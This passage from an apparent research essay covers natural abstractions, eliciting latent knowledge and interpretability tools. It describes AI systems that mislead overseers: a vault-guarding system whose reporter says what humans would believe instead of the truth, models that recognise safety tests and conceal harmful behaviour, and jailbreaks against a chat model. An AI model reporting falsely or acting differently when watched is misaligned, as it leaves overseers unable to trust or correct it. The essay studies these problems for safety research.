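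This objection is weaker when people can run Bob's model forwards. They can fix his latents, have the model generate an example of X₂, and read Alice's concept off it. Since Bob's latents nearly determine her concept, the reading will nearly always be right. So if the model can generate X₂ quickly, the concept can't be unbreakably encrypted in its latents. The method requires somebody to locate the latents and recognise the concept in X₂. It also requires a model that can generate X₂ from its latents, and many networks predict in only one direction.

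Chan and colleagues mention existing work on a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits. They think the results might mostly carry over or might need major changes. One reviewer of their post argued that the theory also needs learning theory to establish which abstractions a learner can acquire with realistic data and computation.

### Where to divide the world

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on X₁ and X₂, and that choice can create or remove a natural latent, as with the two particles in the first section. In an example adapted from a comment on Harwood and Gillen's post, two devices each record the same k-bit message, followed by k bits of their own noise. If X₁ and X₂ are the two recordings, the message is a natural latent with no error. If X₁ instead contains both copies of the message and the first device's noise, and X₂ contains only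 the second device's noise, the two parts are independent and the only natural latent is a constant, which carries no information.

The die has the same problem. Alice gets a useful latent when she splits 200 rolls into two halves of 100. If she treats each roll as a separate variable, she gets almost nothing that every roll determines on its own, because one roll reveals little about the bias.

For physical objects, separation in space or time suggests a division that many minds would find on their own. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ this way, though their mathematics doesn't require it. It is less clear what the two parts should be for a promise or a right. Two people might treat a promise as linking what someone says on Monday to what he does on Friday, but a mind that groups events differently could miss the concept without making any wrong predictions. Chan and colleagues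 note that there is no good theory for extracting the right variables from a system.

### Better predictors and trained networks

The agents need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so Bob may know many other things that Alice does not. Small disagreements about X₁ and X₂ also do little harm. Suppose Alice reads a label with five possible values from each of X₁ and X₂, and the two labels differ with probability p in her model. If Alice's and Bob's probabilities never differ by more than δ for any event involving X₁ and X₂, the labels differ with probability at most p + δ in Bob's model. When p + δ is 0.01 and Bob's latents mediate perfectly, they determine Alice's label to within about 0.1 bits.

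However, people want advanced AI systems largely for their better predictions, and where a system's predictions are much better, δ is large and the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound is also only an average, and a strong optimiser can seek out the rare situations where the two models disagree.

Trained networks are also not Bayesian agents with neatly separated latents, though the theorem applies to them in a rather trivial way. If a network reads the first half of the rolls and then predicts the second, everything it uses about the first half passes through its activations at any given stage. Together, those activations mediate between the two halves in the network's own model, so they must encode Alice's rounded frequency if the network predicts as she does. This shows only that the information is somewhere among perhaps millions of numbers, not that any small or recognisable part of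 the network carries it.

Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect a recognisable part. A system that must pass its information through a narrow channel should tend towards the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with missing inputs should tend towards variables that many inputs reveal. Neither reason is a theorem about training, but Ziyin and Chuang prove one for deep linear networks, which can compute only linear functions. They show that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, leads two such networks of different sizes, trained on different data, to the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. Most networks that fit the data equally well lack this property, so the agreement comes from the training process, which the natural latents theorem does not cover. Ziyin and Chuang also list at least six ways in which the agreement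 can break down.

### What a full theorem would license

Suppose that mathematicians extend the theorem to trained networks, realistic disagreements and limited computation, and that "the oak is alive" is a natural latent over the oak's leaves this summer and next summer. Researchers would then have grounds, which they lack today, to assume that any system that predicts the leaves as well as the oak's owner does has the concept in usable form. A failed search for the concept would therefore suggest a problem with their tools. They could also confirm a match by testing a candidate variable for mediation and redundancy, instead of mostly comparing its behaviour with examples, as they do now. Developers could expect the concept to survive when they replace the system with a more capable one, as long as the new system's predictions about the leaves stay close to the owner's. Wentworth and Lorell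 make a similar suggestion for science, that researchers who work with natural latents can expect their concepts to carry over into later theories.

The theorem may also support Wentworth's guess that any mind that predicts people will have the concept "easy for a human to understand". That concept could be a natural latent over how well two large groups of students learn from the same textbook, because it can be inferred from either group's results and explains most of what the two groups' results have in common.

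Most everyday concepts probably need more than one latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says words like "car" and "tree" probably correspond to structures made of several latents, each natural given the others, and gives a relatively simple model of clustering as an example of work in progress. Nobody has shown that "healthy" or "fair" has such a structure, let alone how a person weighs the two against each other. Even a complete theorem would not help anyone connect a system's goals to the right variable, because the inequalities above would still hold if the system's goal were to kill the oak.

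## Getting a model to say what it knows when its concepts may differ from ours

The owner of the oak would not need to search an AI system's internals if she could ask it whether the tree is alive and rely on the answer. Relying on the answer is hard when the system has information that nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name and its standard example.

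In their example, a camera films a diamond in a vault, and an AI system operates the vault's defences. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video that will follow. A search procedure tries many action sequences, a model of human judgment rates the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence with the best rating.

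Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Suppose one lets a thief take the diamond and leave a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so the sequence gets a high rating. But the predictor could hardly have forecast that video without some internal representation of the screen. People want to get that information by asking, "Is the diamond still in the room?"

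### Two reporters with the same training score

Developers add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in English. They train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues describe two very different reporters that this training could produce.

The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, the translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains a diamond. The human simulator uses only the predicted video and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that belief as its answer. When the thief leaves the screen in front of the camera, the direct translator outputs "no" and the human simulator outputs "yes".

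Both reporters get every training question right, because the developers chose questions that people answer correctly. If a few labels are wrong, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistakes.

Better labels solve only part of the problem. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video, so the label would be right even if an onlooker would be fooled. This catches a reporter that simulates the onlooker, but not one that simulates an ideal onlooker who thinks of every trick a human could devise. Developers could also give the labellers AI assistants that teach them new science. A reporter would then pass by simulating people with that education, and it would still miss any tampering that relies on physics the assistants could not teach with the available computing power.

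*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this difficulty as a theorem. The paper models the world as a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable value according to the system's own model. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make one in some situation outside it, a training method with no preference among agents that do equally well in training may produce one that simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, every agent with a perfect score simulates the evaluators.

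The theorem assumes that people and the system share all their variables and have the same names for them. So even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true in a very strong form, feedback on answers is not sufficient. Shared concepts can still help in cases the theorem does not cover, since a training method may be more likely to produce some agents than others, or researchers may look inside the system.

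### Which reporter is simpler

The most common proposal is to prefer simplicity. The human simulator seems to need a complete model of how people perceive and reason, while the direct translator needs only a mapping for the concepts in the question. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the human simulator's length depends only on people, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's length depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If the predictor reasons about solid objects, the translator is short. If it reasons about molecules, atoms or quantum fields, each additional layer can make the translator longer, and it may become longer than the human simulator.

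The idealised learner from the second section gives a concept of K bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the difference in length between the translator and the human simulator matters a great deal. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits. If one of the predictor's billion variables gives the diamond's location, the translator needs only about 30 bits to point to it, and starts with an enormous lead. If the translator takes two million bits, the human simulator starts with an enormous lead, and no amount of training data reduces it because the two agree on every label.

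If the translator is simpler than the human simulator, that lead also protects it against some wrong labels. Suppose the learner assumes that each label has a 1% chance of being wrong. Each mistake that the human simulator reproduces and the translator doesn't then shifts the odds toward the simulator by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. A lead of a million bits would outweigh about 150,000 such mistakes, and a lead of 1,000 bits about 150. Friedl and colleagues' result about mistakes does not apply to this learner, because the learner gives up some of its training score for simplicity.

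However, the million-bit figure applies only if the reporter has to build a model of people from scratch. A predictor that learned from videos of people, or from their writing, probably already contains one. If the hypothesis is true, "what the guard believes about the diamond" may be as natural a concept as the diamond's location. In that case the human simulator would also need only a short pointer, and simplicity would no longer separate it from a reporter that answers honestly.

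In that case, people would have a short list of candidates, because under the discreteness claim the reporter might track the diamond's location, the picture on the camera, the guard's belief or the belief of the best available experts, but not a blend of them. A few staged thefts, in which the labeller knows what happened and the guard doesn't, would rule out the picture and the guard's belief. The experts' belief is harder to rule out because it agrees with the truth in every case that experts can label. To rule it out, researchers would have to examine how each variable affects the predictor's other forecasts. The diamond's location should change the forecast for a pressure sensor under the pedestal even when nobody will read the sensor, whereas a belief should mainly change forecasts of what people say and do.

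### Finding the diamond in the predictor's own statistics

*What Does the Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) proposes a different method, which needs no labels and starts from the predictor's probabilities for the video. The natural summary of the video is the information that many frames share, including the diamond's shape and any tiny flaw in it. If the thief's screen shows a diamond without the flaw, the flaw in the early frames no longer helps predict the later ones. A researcher could then conclude that the later "diamond" is a different object.

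A thief who plays back a recording of the real diamond would defeat this test, because the flaw would appear in every frame. The post claims only that the test would detect an imperfect imitation. It leaves two other problems open. Nobody knows how to separate the summary into its parts, such as the diamond, the wall and the lighting. And an efficient predictor might compute only what the screen will show, not where the real diamond is. Nobody could then elicit the diamond's location from it, although people might be able to work out the location themselves using the predictor's general knowledge of how objects move.

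Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem does not solve this problem either, because it assumes that both parties make the same forecasts, and people and the predictor make different forecasts for plans that people cannot follow.

### If the concepts do not match

If the predictor's concepts are far from ours, we still face the worst case that Christiano and colleagues set out to solve. They find it plausible that AI systems will mostly use familiar concepts, and they do not think a clean mismatch, such as a system that reasons in quantum fields, is very likely. They worry more about internals so messy that people would not recognise them as abstractions.

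They tried several other ways to favour the direct translator and found a counterexample to each. One was to reward reporters that can answer early, before the predictor has finished its forecast. This should favour the direct translator, because the predictor must work out where the diamond is before it can predict the video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. The quickest reporter is therefore one that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so.

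"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that, in practice, developers train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that imitates people will not report tampering that people cannot see, so a lone warning is probably genuine. This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

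### Experiments on language models

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the truth inside language models without any labels. They took yes-or-no questions and fed a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to give each version a probability of being true. Two requirements guided the training: the probabilities p₊ and p₋ of the two versions should add up to one, and the probe should be confident. The quantity to minimise was

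(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a probe that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tests a probe, trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets. Its averages exclude one model that had trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the real ones had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed high (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

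The result suggests that a model's activations can contain correct answers that its output does not. But the method cannot distinguish truth from other consistent properties. A probe that tracked "most people would say yes" would satisfy both requirements, and so would the human simulator. As *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains, the method first removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, which is that one ends in "yes" and the other in "no". It then treats the next most prominent difference as knowledge, though it may be something else.

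Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 23 + 45 = 78. They made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets. They then trained probes only on Alice's examples, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, and applied them to Bob's, where the two differ.

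The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so chance is 0.5. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the score of a probe that follows Bob and the score of one that follows the truth. It recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On those hard questions, a probe that follows Bob scores 0.53 and one that follows the truth scores 0.87, which puts the method's probe at about 0.79. Probes on the middle layers followed the truth most reliably, and probes on later layers behaved less predictably.

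Burns and colleagues' method did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the examples together, which the researchers describe as its intended use. A separate detector, which flagged unusual patterns in the probes' readings without any examples of Bob, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. Such a detector would help people decide when to distrust a model, even if they could not recover the right answer.

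These experiments are encouraging about the case in which people and the model share concepts. The probe could have learned to track either the truth or the model's output, and in the middle layers it mostly tracked the truth. But the models had learned from human text, and scoring the probes required questions whose answers people already knew, so the experiments did not test a mismatch of concepts. The largest models in Mallen and colleagues' study had about 12 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's leading systems.

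Newer work replaces the probe with a language model. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues trained language models as general-purpose explainers of activations, called activation oracles. Friedl and colleagues cite these oracles among the methods for predicting a model's beliefs. An oracle can answer many more kinds of question than a probe, but it is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and it starts with an extensive model of what people believe. This makes the human simulator easy to learn, so good answers on checkable questions are weaker evidence of direct translation when they come from an oracle than when they come from a simple probe.

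### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

A system's concepts may also change after people have given it a goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the earliest detailed treatment of this problem. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

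His solution is to map the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that each new state gets the value of the old state it corresponds to. He also maps the old states to the new ones, and adjusts both maps to make the two models agree. The agent should be able to translate a state from either model into the other, predict the effect of an action there, translate back, and get nearly the same result as if it had made the prediction in the model it started from. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

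De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs of the search, the ends of the new corridor mapped to the ends of the old one, the second place to the second, and the fourth to the third. The middle place mapped to the two old inner places with about equal probability. The agent's goal therefore stayed where most people would put it, at the right end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models.

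De Blanc's method fails if the corridor gets a sixth place with a screen that shows the view from the right end. The old model has to predict what the agent sees, and in that model only the right end gives that view. The sixth place therefore maps to the right end, and the agent values standing in front of the screen as much as reaching its real goal. Christiano and colleagues raise the same objection about the vault, where the method would match a vault with a rigged camera to one with a safe diamond. A natural abstraction of the diamond would help because researchers could then match the two models on something besides sensor readings.

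Concepts do not always carry over smoothly, even between theories that physicists understand well. When two equally bright beams of light cross, wave theory can predict a pattern of dark and bright stripes, with the bright ones four times as bright as a single beam. The older theory, which treats light as rays, predicts even light, twice as bright as one beam. As the wavelength shrinks towards zero, the stripes get thinner but keep their full contrast, so the brightness at a given point never settles. Only an average over an area wider than a stripe matches the ray theory, and the wave theory does not determine which area to use. Physicists make a similar choice when they derive entropy from the motion of molecules and have to decide how finely to distinguish one arrangement of molecules from another. To explain why entropy increases, they also have to assume that the universe began in a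 state of very low entropy.

This is a good argument against the idea that every mind, whatever its scale, must arrive at the same concepts, but it is weaker for minds of similar scale. Every observer whose detector is much wider than a stripe measures nearly the same average, so people and ordinary cameras agree about the brightness. Only an observer smaller than a stripe would find the concept useless. The same applies to the diamond in the vault, because the predictor learns about it from a camera that people built to show what they would see.

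Networks might share our concepts because they learn mostly from photographs and text that people produced, rather than because the world favours those concepts. Both explanations predict the same result for a system that learns from human data. They differ for a system that learns mainly from data unlike anything people perceive, such as readings from particle detectors, and the vault's worst case seems most likely to arise in such a system.

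### Training the model to use human concepts

If an AI system would not learn human concepts on its own, developers can try to train it to use them. Researchers use the term "representational alignment" for the degree to which a system represents things the way people do.

Sorting actions as people do might help a system learn human values. Suppose people sort 1,000 actions into 20 groups of 50 similar ones, and the actions in each group are either all acceptable or all harmful. A system that uses the same groups can learn what is acceptable by trying one action from each. If half the groups are harmful, it makes ten harmful choices. A system whose groups cut across ours learns nothing about one action from another, so it has to try all 1,000 and makes 500 harmful choices. This calculation assumes that actions that seem alike also have similar value, which is often false. For example, taking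 home an umbrella with the owner's permission looks just like taking it without permission.

Interchange intervention training is one way to teach a network a human concept. Developers write down a simple causal model in which, for example, the answer to "Is the diamond there?" depends on one variable, and they assign a block of the network's activations to that variable. They run the network on a scene with a diamond and on a scene without one, copy the block's activations from the second run into the first, and train the network until its answer changes to "no", as the causal model requires. The block then controls the answer. But if people can correctly label all the training scenes, the block may come to represent "people would think there is a diamond" instead of "there is a diamond", because both concepts give the same answers on those scenes.

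Christiano and colleagues considered a more ambitious version, in which developers search for the changes to people's model of the world that most improve its predictions. People could then answer questions with the improved model. But the improved model may drop the concept of a diamond, or keep the word and change what it refers to.

Both methods probably also reduce performance. A system that has to reason in human concepts may predict worse than one that is free to choose its own, and the loss grows with the distance between the two sets of concepts. Training for human concepts therefore reduces performance most when the natural abstraction hypothesis is far from true, which is also when people most need that training.

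*Constituting What Counts*, a 2026 philosophy-based proposal, would instead have people decide which lasting objects exist in a scene and have the system infer what happens to them. It divides the work this way because people are accountable for what matters, and it does not depend on machines being unable to identify objects. In the vault, people would specify the diamond, the pedestal and the camera, and the system would report a theft or a swap. This keeps the system's answers about things people care about, but a system that had learned to predict human opinion could still leave out any theft that people would not notice.

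## Interpretability: which units to look for

Interpretability researchers try to read a system's internal computation so that they don't have to rely on its answers. This involves two jobs. One is simplifying the network, which means replacing its millions of numbers with a smaller circuit that behaves the same way. For example, researchers found that a small network trained to add hours on a clock face (where 9 + 5 = 2) does it with sines and cosines. Anyone can check such a result by running the circuit and the network on the same inputs.

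The other job is labelling the network's parts by saying what each one stands for in the world, such as the diamond in the vault. Labels are harder to check because each is a claim about every situation in which the part is active, including untested ones.

Only labelling depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose that whenever variable 17 exceeds variable 40, the vault's predictor forecasts that the inner door will open. A researcher could verify and use this rule without knowing what either variable refers to. Simplifying requires only that the network have a shorter description in some terms, while labelling also requires those terms to match concepts that people have or could learn. If the predictor's concepts are too alien, every label for variable 17 will be wrong in some cases.

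For safety, people mostly need labels, since the rule about variables 17 and 40 doesn't tell them whether a thief is in the room. *Natural Abstractions*, by Chan and colleagues, reproduces a remark in which Wentworth complains that many interpretability researchers have not yet absorbed this. He also thinks they need to define mathematically the things in the world that they match internals to, because a phrase like "detects trees" does not settle what counts as a tree.

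Chan and colleagues agree that labels must connect to real things, but they think the field already works on this and that simplifying helps. People usually understand a network's inputs, so if they know how the network computes an activation from them, they can test a guess about what the activation means. For instance, researchers became more confident that one neuron in an image classifier detected cars when they found that it responded to windows above wheels.

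Wentworth answered that a network is already a circuit whose inputs people understand, so if understanding the inputs were enough, there would be nothing left to interpret. He thought the approach had worked for very small circuits, such as edge detectors and the clock arithmetic, but broke down in the later layers of image classifiers. His critics largely accepted the point about scale. One of them suggested that researchers could use the hypothesis by finding a part of the network that is a natural abstraction, then looking at a few examples that activate it. If the list of natural concepts is short, a few examples will identify the right one, much as a baby learns "apple". But this works only if the part contains a single concept, so researchers first have to divide the network in the right places.

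### Why researchers cannot choose the units

In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth sums up this problem with the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology." Researchers have variously treated single neurons, directions in the space of activations, or low-rank components (simple pieces that add up to a weight matrix) as a network's natural units. All of these are easy to measure, but they tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. Wentworth takes this property, called polysemanticity, as a sign that researchers picked the units for convenience.

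For example, suppose a network tracks the temperature T and the noise level N of a room. One neuron stores T + N and another stores T − N. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so a researcher who labels individual neurons finds only mixtures. Half the sum of the two neurons' values is exactly T. But the reason to prefer T and N to their sum and difference comes from the room, where a radiator changes only the temperature and a radio changes only the noise.

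Wentworth disputes the view that polysemanticity is unavoidable because the world and the networks that model it are endlessly complicated. He argues that a badly chosen set of units makes any system look complicated. For example, a decision tree that compares one variable at a time with fixed thresholds needs 199 final branches to decide whether one whole number between 1 and 100 is larger than another, while comparing the numbers directly takes one step. He also points to biology, where mutations can connect almost any regulatory molecule to any gene, yet evolved networks are full of patterns that people can recognise. Around 2015 most people expected neural networks to be inscrutable too, until the researcher Chris Olah looked for structure and found it.

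These examples make it plausible that better units exist, but a researcher could use the same argument to explain away any failure. If her units mix meanings, she may have chosen badly, or there may be no right units to find. One way to tell is to look for the units several times independently and see whether the results agree.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the right units?

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, let the data choose the units, within limits. At each word of a text, a layer of the 2019 language model GPT-2 small produces an activation, a list of 768 numbers. An SAE converts the activation into a list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of fixed directions, one for each active feature. Training minimises

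‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f),

where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and S(f) is a penalty that grows as more features become active. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A network may be able to store more concepts than it has neurons, as long as few of those concepts come up at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, so that they could list all of a model's concepts and check, for example, that it would never lie. But they still assume in advance that features are directions and that few are active together, and they choose how many there are.

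In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some number of features is the right one, in the sense of giving a unique and complete set of indivisible features. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, of which roughly 40 were active at a time. The largest SAE had 58% less error than the smallest, and the last doubling still cut the error by about 6%.

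One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete is to add features to it from another SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE tested, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction of the model's activations, so the smaller SAE had been missing information.

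The larger SAEs had a different fault. Because the penalty grows with every active feature, an SAE with enough features can reduce it by using one feature for "blue square" instead of separate ones for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues checked for this by training a second, smaller SAE on the directions of a large one. The smaller SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is real but approximate, as the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

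Divisible features are a bigger problem for SAEs than for the hypothesis. People share the concept "widow" even though it divides into simpler ones. The capital E is more interesting because it concerns the spelling of Einstein's name, not the man. A language model has to predict text, so some of its concepts may reflect the text rather than the world the text describes.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs learn the same features each time they are trained. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up features across the two SAEs and counted a pair as a match if the two directions were close enough. On Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of the 32,768 features matched, and on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 did.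 When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

How much SAEs agree on features depends on their design and training. Longer training raised agreement, and an older type of SAE gave more consistent results than the newer type that Paulo and Belrose mainly used. But larger SAEs agreed less. If SAEs approached a true list of features as they grew, larger ones should agree more.

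Both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same network, so their disagreement shows that the method leaves the units partly undetermined, not that different minds have different concepts. Similarly, someone who saw only the neurons T + N and T − N could not tell which quantities to read from them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports the problem, with the subtitle "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

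Some quantities may not correspond to directions. Researchers studying how a language model tracks its position in a text found that the same activations can be described well either as a family of separate features or as a single curve along which the activation moves. The natural unit here is presumably the position itself, but an SAE splits it into many features.

### A practical test

Imperfect units could still be useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting whether a user of the chat model Gemma 2 9B wanted to do something harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless requests looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The researchers trained each detector on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 new ones,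 with different jailbreaks and different kinds of dangerous-looking harmless requests.

The standard method is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of example. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when the researchers gave it the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE loses relevant information.

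Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many concepts, or it may have one that the SAE fails to find. Either way, the probe's success on new jailbreaks is encouraging for the hypothesis, since something easy to read inside the model kept matching a human category. But people chose that category and supplied the labels, whereas SAEs were supposed to find concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

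SAEs did help the team notice accidental differences between their datasets, such as requests that ended in brackets. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues got similar results on that kind of problem with simple methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until somebody compared them with a strong alternative.

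### Units that come with words attached

In July 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a more positive result, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their units start from the words that a model could say. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the model's final layer, at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts. This gives the matrix

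J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the activation in the chosen layer. Combining J with the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores yields one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "orange" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "orange" at some point. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the strongest word in the lens was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the lens and then, in later layers, "seven". The directions also affect what the model does. After Claude had picked soccer, the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, and Claude answered "Rugby".

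They also split the model's overall representation of a concept into a part that can be built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically held only 6–7% of the variance, but using it to swap one concept for another put the new concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally strong swap of the remainder.

That comparison favours the lens, because the researchers defined its directions by their effect on words and then measured an effect on words. They also report a more surprising result: with the lens directions suppressed, the model could still parse its input and write fluently, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This is good evidence that a large model does some of its thinking in units that people can read.

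It is weaker evidence that the model shares people's concepts. The lens can only output human words, so a concept without a word could show up only as a mixture of nearby words or not at all. The experiments also don't check whether the model's "orange" would match ours in unusual cases.

In another experiment, the lens missed a category that Claude was using. The researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked only for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It appeared when they asked which part of speech would come next.

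All the main results also come from Claude models, which learned mostly from human text, so they provide little evidence about systems that learned from other data.

### What a confirmed hypothesis would add

If the hypothesis were true and well understood, interpretability researchers would have a definition of the units they are looking for. Wentworth hopes for a "grand theorem" that systems shaped by training or evolution tend to develop internal structures that match natural abstractions in their environment. Such a theorem would apply to both brains and neural networks, so researchers could use it to decide which internal structures to treat as units and what those units refer to in the world.

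Researchers could also test whether a list of units is complete. They often measure completeness by how much of the activation the units can rebuild, but the lens result shows that this can mislead, because an SAE could reproduce 93% of a concept's variance and still lose the part that controls what the model says. Mediation is a better measure. If the units account for all the dependence between the first and second halves of a text in the model's own predictions, no other concept carries information from one half to the other. Any remaining dependence, measured in bits, is an upper limit on how much a missing concept could contribute.

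That limit would have to be very tight. Suppose the two halves share 10 bits, and a concept like "nobody is checking this" applies in one text out of a thousand. Knowing whether it applies provides only about 0.011 bits on average, so a list of units that accounts for 99.8% of the shared information could still omit it. Researchers would therefore need to run the test on rare situations separately, which requires some idea of which ones matter.

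If the hypothesis were false, researchers could still simplify networks, but they could not trust labels beyond the cases they had checked. Wentworth thinks existing methods already have this problem. One method changes a fact stored in a model by adjusting a low-rank component of its weights, and he says such edits do not work very robustly. Trying to give a system a new goal through its internal concepts would raise the same problem with more at stake.

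### Useful tools without full understanding

Smith and colleagues doubt that the "true concepts" inside a model exist, and they argue that many goals don't require them. Debugging a strange failure, or detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, may need only a decent approximation of what the model computes. They judge whether a method is on the right track by whether it already does something useful better than simpler methods. SAEs mostly did not, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority and turned to other projects, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

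Critics of this pragmatic approach object that it mixes two standards, understanding a model and improving a score, when a method can do either without the other. Reading a model's internals takes more resources than observing its behaviour, so if both kinds of method compete on the same score, behavioural methods will often win, and work that might have led to real understanding will stop. The critics point to activation oracles and similar tools that put activations into words. Such a tool can look useful even though it may describe structure that is not there, as one tool's developers warn.

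How much this matters depends partly on the hypothesis. If the right units exist, the failure of SAEs is little evidence about the next method, and giving up the search could be a serious mistake. If they don't exist, practical performance is the only sensible standard. But a test like DeepMind's cannot settle the question, because it covers only jailbreaks that people have already thought of, and labels matter most for systems that can do things their testers have not thought of.

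Approximate tools are more reliable as alarms. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the test, and removing those representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. Developers can act on such a warning even if the lens misses most of what the model computes. A reading with no warning is much less informative, since Claude could use the category "adjective" without the lens showing any trace of it.

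## Retargeting a model's internal search

Developers who find a worrying concept active inside a model still have to change what the model does. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes doing this directly. With good enough interpretability tools, he argues, people could look inside a trained system, find its goal and replace it. He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search", and the December 2025 update of *The Plan* still has it as the last step. It works like this:

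1. Find the system's internal concept for the alignment target, which is whatever people want the system to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the process inside the system that searches for plans.
3. Write the concept into that process as its goal.

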